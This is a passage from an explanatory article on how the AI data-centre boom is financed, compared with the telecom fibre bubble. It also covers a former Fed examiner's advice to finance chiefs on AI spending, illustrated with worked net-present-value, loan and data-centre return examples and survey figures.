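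Internet users then enjoyed cheap capacity for years, at the expense of the people who had financed it.

Suppliers helped finance their customers in both the telecom and AI booms. Lucent, which made telecom equipment, lent money to the companies that bought it. When those companies failed, Lucent lost both the loans and future orders. Similarly, if a tenant whose rent Nvidia guarantees went bankrupt, Nvidia would have to cover the rent and would lose the tenant's future orders.

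The clearest difference between hyperscalers and the fibre builders is that hyperscalers have much more cash of their own. Many fibre builders were young companies with little other income, so they were more like CoreWeave than Microsoft. By Moody's figures, the hyperscalers and CoreWeave could cover about 80% of their 2026 capital spending from a year's cash flow, whereas a new fibre company had to raise nearly all the money it spent.

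But the Fed qualified its analysis by noting that strong cash flows held down borrowing at least until this year. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2025) had already said that outside investors would provide about half of AI infrastructure spending over the next five years, mostly as debt. If that proves right, hyperscalers will look more like the telecom companies as the build-out goes on, though their older businesses will still protect their lenders.

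Another difference is that fibre lasts for decades and servers last about six years, which makes AI the riskier investment. Whoever bought a bankrupt fibre network cheaply could wait for demand to catch up. If AI customers arrive five years late, most of the chips that hyperscalers bought in 2026 will be near the end of their useful lives.

### Ratings that assume AI will pay

None of these findings shows whether the investment will earn a good return. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) warns that circular financing makes the real demand for AI hard to gauge. The Bank of England thinks the companies' commitments could come under strain if investors lowered their expectations of AI revenue, but it doesn't predict that investors will. Warsh said in November that the Fed's staff had begun to model several outcomes, from a growth boom to an AI disappointment.

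S&P Global Ratings reviewed Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and SpaceX around September 2026 and found that none of the six quantified the return from its AI investment. S&P therefore assumes the investment will succeed, and sets a limit on how much debt each company can carry at its current rating.

Such limits often compare debt with EBITDA. Suppose a company has $240 billion of debt and $200 billion of EBITDA, and its limit is 1.5 times EBITDA. Its debt is 1.2 times EBITDA, so it can borrow another $60 billion. If AI disappoints and EBITDA falls to $150 billion, the same debt is 1.6 times EBITDA, which is over the limit. The company then has to cut spending, sell shares or risk a lower rating, which would raise the interest rate on its next bonds.

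A limit like this protects lenders reasonably well, but a company can stay within it while making a bad investment. Suppose another company has $100 billion of debt and $150 billion of EBITDA. It borrows $100 billion more for servers that bring in $20 billion a year for five years and are then worthless. The servers earn back only their price, so shareholders cover all the interest. Yet while the servers are running, the company's debt is only about 1.2 times its EBITDA, comfortably below the limit.

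A high rating is therefore hardly evidence at all that AI will pay, because S&P started by assuming that it would.

The leases will count toward these limits before anyone knows whether AI revenues justify the spending. Rating agencies generally treat a lease as debt once it begins. If the $1.14 trillion of future leases resemble the 15-year lease in the earlier example, they will add about $740 billion of liabilities over the next few years, nearly as much as the seven companies' existing $800 billion of debt. Even if the companies issue no more bonds, their EBITDA will have to grow quickly to keep the ratios where they are.

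## A former bank examiner's advice to finance chiefs

The hyperscalers' earnings will keep pace with their debts only if customers buy much more AI, and finance chiefs increasingly influence those purchases. According to Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte*, 54% of finance leaders in one survey oversee their whole company's investment in AI and technology.

Mark Williams, a former Federal Reserve bank examiner who teaches finance at Boston University, advised a group of chief financial officers in New York on 10 November 2026. "I think it's going to be reduced," he said of AI spending, because companies would look more closely at each investment as financing became harder to get. But he also warned, "If we do nothing, then we're going to lose our competitive edge," according to Estrada (2026) in *CFOs face a tough choice on AI spending as borrowing costs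 rise*.

This is one expert's judgement, given at a dinner sponsored by Deloitte, which sells consulting to finance departments. His forecast has no number or date, so it would be hard to prove wrong. His recommendations are mostly standard corporate finance and are sound whether or not the forecast comes true. They also show how a careful customer would decide whether AI is worth paying for.

### What future savings are worth today

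Williams told the finance chiefs to "assume the cost of capital is going up". Six days earlier, Josh Putnam of the consulting firm EY-Parthenon had also predicted that borrowing costs would stay high into 2027, according to Estrada (2026) in *The midterms won't ease borrowing costs. Here's what CFOs should do now*. Putnam advised companies to work out which investments earn more than their cost of capital and move money away from the rest.

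Companies usually test this by calculating a project's net present value. They estimate what the project will save each year, convert each amount into its value today, and subtract the upfront cost. At a 7% cost of capital, $1.07 in a year is worth $1 today. If the net present value is positive, the project earns more than its cost of capital.

Suppose an AI project costs $10 million now and saves $3.1 million at the end of each of the next four years. At a 7% discount rate, the first year's saving is worth $2.90 million today and the fourth year's is worth $2.36 million. All four savings together are worth $10.50 million, so the project's net present value is $0.50 million.

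| What changes | Cost of capital | Net present value |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7% | +$0.50m |
| Money costs more | 10% | –$0.17m |
| All four savings arrive a year late | 7% | –$0.19m |
| Savings are 10% smaller | 7% | –$0.55m |
| Savings are 10% smaller and money costs more | 10% | –$1.16m |

A 10% shortfall in savings does more damage than a three-point rise in the cost of capital. The project stops being worthwhile if the cost of capital reaches about 9.2% or if savings fall just 5% short. Few companies can predict their savings from AI to within 5%, so a finance chief should probably spend more time checking the savings estimate than worrying about interest rates.

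Interest rates matter even less when a company pays for AI by the month. If it spends $100,000 on tokens and saves $110,000 of other costs in the same month, it comes out ahead whether its cost of capital is 7% or 10%. Higher rates are therefore a weak reason for the typical customer to cut back, but a better one for companies that must spend heavily before they see any benefit, such as those reorganising whole departments around AI or building data centres.

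Williams also argued that regulatory uncertainty after the midterm elections could lower companies' growth assumptions, and with them the net present value of their projects. At least 14 Ohio towns had just voted to restrict data centres. EY-Parthenon's chief economist, Gregory Daco, expects a backlash if households see AI raising power costs while few people benefit. A backlash would hurt data-centre builders directly, but it would affect an insurer that uses a chatbot only if the insurer's supplier raised prices.

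Uncertainty doesn't automatically make a project worth less. If the savings are equally likely to be $2.1 million or $4.1 million a year, the calculation still uses the average, $3.1 million. But a wide range of outcomes makes it valuable to be able to stop early.

### Deciding in advance when to stop

Williams recommended setting explicit measures of success or failure. Such measures can be worth a lot of money. For example, a hypothetical AI project costs $10 million and has a 50% chance of saving $18 million and a 50% chance of saving nothing. Ignoring interest, a company that spends the whole $10 million at once loses $1 million on average.

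Now the company spends $2 million on a trial first, and spends the other $8 million only if the trial meets a target. Half the time it loses $2 million, and half the time it gains $8 million, so it makes $3 million on average. This assumes that the trial's result is accurate and that the company stops when the trial fails. Setting the target beforehand helps the company stop, because the managers who proposed a project can nearly always find a reason to continue.

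This kind of discipline doesn't have to reduce total spending on AI. A company that would have spent $10 million regardless now spends $6 million on average, but so does a company that would otherwise have refused the gamble and spent nothing.

Most organisations would need several business days or longer to pause AI use if costs passed approved limits, according to Deloitte's *North American CFOs cite AI cost-governance gaps in third-quarter 2026 survey* (2026). In the second quarter, Deloitte's *CFOs Face Pressure to Deploy AI Quickly* (2026) found that 96% of finance chiefs were at least somewhat confident in how their company governed AI. One company reportedly ran up $500 million in fees for Anthropic's Claude in a month, according to Landymore's *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* (2026). At that rate, a five-day delay would cost more than $80 million.

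Williams also wanted companies to connect what they spend on a project to financial results. Amazon had instead ranked employees by how many tokens they used, and Meta had considered AI use in performance reviews. Tokens cost money, so a ranking like Amazon's rewards employees for spending more, whether or not the company benefits. Both companies have since dropped their leaderboards.

An insurer could instead track the full cost of settling a claim, including wages, AI fees and fixing mistakes. If that cost falls from $20 to $14 and the insurer settles 500,000 claims a year, it saves $3 million a year. But it has to count the wages it actually pays, because saving employees time doesn't by itself reduce payroll.

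### Short loans and long ones

Williams suggested that companies consider shorter-term financing instead of automatically borrowing for the long term. For AI, the best reason is that the technology ages quickly. If a company takes out a ten-year loan at 7% for the $10 million project, it will still owe $700,000 of interest a year for six years after the savings end, or $4.2 million in total. The company could invest the savings elsewhere as they come in, but it would then rely on that investment to pay for the loan.

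A short loan also avoids locking in a high rate. But the company has to replace the loan when it ends, perhaps at an even higher rate. The table compares ways of borrowing $10 million for four years and repaying it at the end. The one-year loans start at a lower rate because short-term borrowing was generally cheaper in autumn 2026.

| Loan | Rate | Total interest over four years |
|---|---|---|
| One four-year loan | 7% throughout | $2.8m |
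| Four one-year loans, steady rates | 6% throughout | $2.4m |
| Four one-year loans, falling rates | 6%, 5%, 4%, 3% | $1.8m |
| Four one-year loans, rising rates | 6%, 7.5%, 9%, 10.5% | $3.3m |

The one-year loans cost more in total if rates rise by more than about two thirds of a point each year. This is a problem for Williams, because someone who expects capital to become more expensive has a good reason to fix the rate now. After the Fed raised rates in September, Yiming Ma, a finance professor at Columbia Business School, pointed out that a first increase is usually followed by more. Floating-rate loans became more expensive immediately, she said in Estrada (2026), *When it comes to rate hikes, CFOs aren't counting on a 'one-and-done'*. Long-term yields had also risen sharply, so companies couldn't avoid higher rates by choosing a different maturity.

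On 4 November, Williams himself had advised companies that rely on commercial paper to consider longer-term funding. Large companies sell commercial paper to investors to borrow for up to about nine months, and Williams warned that political gridlock could make short-term borrowing costs spike. He also advised these companies to use several sources of finance and arrange credit lines with more than one bank.

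The two pieces of advice are consistent if the aim is to match the loan's length to the life of whatever it pays for. For a four-year project, nine months is too short and ten years is too long. With a four-year loan at 7%, the company could repay the $10 million with interest in equal payments of $2.95 million a year, just under the $3.1 million it saves.

### When customers pay late

Williams also advised finance chiefs to consider whether their customers could pay if the economy weakened. A company with $10 billion of annual sales, whose customers take 60 days to pay, has about $1.6 billion in unpaid customer bills, or accounts receivable, at any time. If a recession makes customers take 75 days, the company would need roughly another $400 million in cash, even if every customer eventually pays.

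That is ten times the $40 million AI budget of the similar company in the earlier example. Cancelling all its AI spending would hardly help, but a finance chief who is short of cash may start with whatever is easiest to cancel, and many AI subscriptions can end within months. Cloud companies should ask the same question about OpenAI, because so much of their backlog depends on it.

Several of these problems could occur together. Yiming Ma gave the example of expensive oil, which raises inflation, and therefore interest rates, but also raises many companies' production costs. A company that tests each problem separately may conclude that it could survive either one, and never check whether it could survive both. In the AI project above, higher financing costs alone turn a small gain into a loss of $0.17 million. If savings are also weaker, the loss grows to $1.16 million.

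On 4 November, Williams recommended changing several assumptions at once in this way, and allowing for stricter covenants (loan conditions, such as a limit on total debt). Daco recommended testing each investment against a range of financing costs. Williams also suggested that companies build their own economic models in case a government shutdown delays official data, and that government contractors prepare for late payments.

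"Hold your chief risk officers close," Williams told the dinner guests. A chief risk officer looks for threats to the company as a whole. The treasurer may test higher interest rates while the sales department tests late payments and the technology department tests the AI project, each assuming that everything else stays normal. The risk officer can combine these tests. The risk officer also gets no credit for launching an AI project, and so has less reason to exaggerate its savings.

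### Whether finance chiefs are cutting back

Surveys give little support to Williams's forecast so far. Most companies planned to spend more on AI or technology in 2026, though many were trying harder to control the cost.

In October 2025, well before the Fed raised rates, Gartner (2026) surveyed more than 300 finance leaders. Of these, 75% planned to increase their technology budgets in 2026, and 48% planned to do so by at least 10%. Those plans largely survived a fall in confidence. Grant Thornton's *CFOs ramp up technology investment despite record low economic confidence* (2026) found that only 37% of US finance chiefs were optimistic about the economy in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share in five years, yet 67% expected to spend more on IT and digital projects.

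Questions specifically about AI produced similar answers. In July, 85% of financial services and insurance firms planned to raise their AI budgets over the next year, according to PYMNTS's *85% of Financial Firms Plan AI Budget Increases* (2026). In October, nearly four in five chief executives told the accounting firm KPMG that AI would remain a top investment priority for three years, according to Marketplace's *America's CEOs are spending big on AI, new KPMG survey finds* (2026).

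The most striking figure on the other side comes from the software company Cloudera, which found that 89% of organisations had scaled back or redesigned their AI plans in 2026 because of token costs, according to Kelly (2026) in *'AI's price tag is starting to shape its path through the enterprise'*. That 89% may include companies whose spending rose, since a company can redesign its plans by moving half its work to a cheaper model and still spend more than it did the year before. Cloudera also sells data and AI software, so it may benefit when customers worry about what they pay elsewhere.

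In U.S. Bank's August survey of 1,000 finance leaders, *Finance leaders acting on opportunities, not waiting for perfect conditions* (2026), 51% of those whose companies track AI costs had exceeded their AI budgets over the past year. In a smaller survey by SpendHound, which sells help with software purchasing, 46% had overspent on AI in 2025, compared with 37% on ordinary finance software. More than half weren't confident they were paying a fair price, according to Bacudo's *Finance leaders wary of fair AI pricing, survey finds* (2026).

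AI sellers benefit when customers overspend, until the finance chief notices. Uber, for example, capped each employee's token spending at $1,500 a month. That still allows $18,000 a year, about 70 times the median of $258 per employee that larger US firms planned to spend in 2026. Caps like this leave the typical company room to spend far more, but they restrain the heaviest users, who supply most of the AI labs' business revenue.

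Finance chiefs seem to expect this tension to continue. In a spring Deloitte survey of 1,434 finance leaders in 26 countries, 60% expected AI costs and complexity to rise substantially through 2027, but 43% still put AI and automation among their top three priorities, according to ESG Dive. Deloitte's Ed Hardy thinks companies will keep paying where AI lets them do something new or work more efficiently, but that eventually "some use cases won't make sense".

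Borrowing costs were only part of finance chiefs' concern. In U.S. Bank's survey, 35% named them as a top risk, up from 31% in the spring. Estrada (2026) reports in *83% of CFOs say U.S. stocks are overvalued* that the share of finance chiefs in Deloitte's survey who thought it was a good time to take greater risks had fallen from 59% to 53%. Both surveys ended before the Fed's September rate increase, so they can't show how finance chiefs reacted to it.

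Hagy (2026) reported in *Economic confidence increases, but businesses pull back on spending* that businesses had already become more careful about spending in general by then. If AI budgets keep growing anyway, businesses will have to find the money. In *CIO Planning for 2027*, Gartner expects IT budgets to grow by an average of 3.7% in 2027 and funding for AI agents to grow by 31.8%.

A company with a $100 million IT budget might spend $5 million of it on agents. In 2027 its budget would grow by $3.7 million, of which $1.6 million would go to agents. If both growth rates continued, by the fifth year the increase in agent spending would be larger than the increase in the whole budget. The company would then have to cut other technology spending or take the money from elsewhere, most likely wages. Gartner's 2025 survey may show early signs of this. Average growth in human resources budgets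 fell from 2.4% to 0.7%, partly because companies were hiring less and expected AI to make the work more efficient.

### What smaller budgets would do to a data centre

Slower growth in customers' AI budgets would be enough to disappoint the hyperscalers, even without cuts. Even Tunguz's low estimate requires AI revenue to grow by 55% a year for five years. At 31.8% a year, it would reach less than half the amount he thinks is needed. Gartner's figure covers only agents and leaves out consumers and many start-ups. Companies have also tended to spend more on AI than they budgeted, so actual growth could be much faster.

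The $100 billion data centre from the earlier example needs $27 billion of revenue a year to earn a 9% return. Most of its costs are fixed, so a small fall in revenue eliminates a large share of the return.

| Revenue | Left after depreciation and running costs | Return on $100bn |
|---|---|---|
| $27.0bn, as planned | $9.0bn | 9.0% |
| $24.3bn, 10% lower | $6.3bn | 6.3% |
| $21.6bn, 20% lower | $3.6bn | 3.6% |

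If a hyperscaler had borrowed the whole $100 billion at 5.5%, it could still pay its $5.5 billion of annual interest after a 10% fall in revenue, though the return would be below its cost of capital. After a 20% fall, its older businesses would have to contribute $1.9 billion a year toward the interest.

A neocloud that borrows at 15% needs $33 billion of revenue to break even. If its customers spent 10% less than that, it would be $3.3 billion short every year, with no older business to make up the difference. Williams expects heavily indebted companies to reconsider their plans first, while those with strong finances keep investing.
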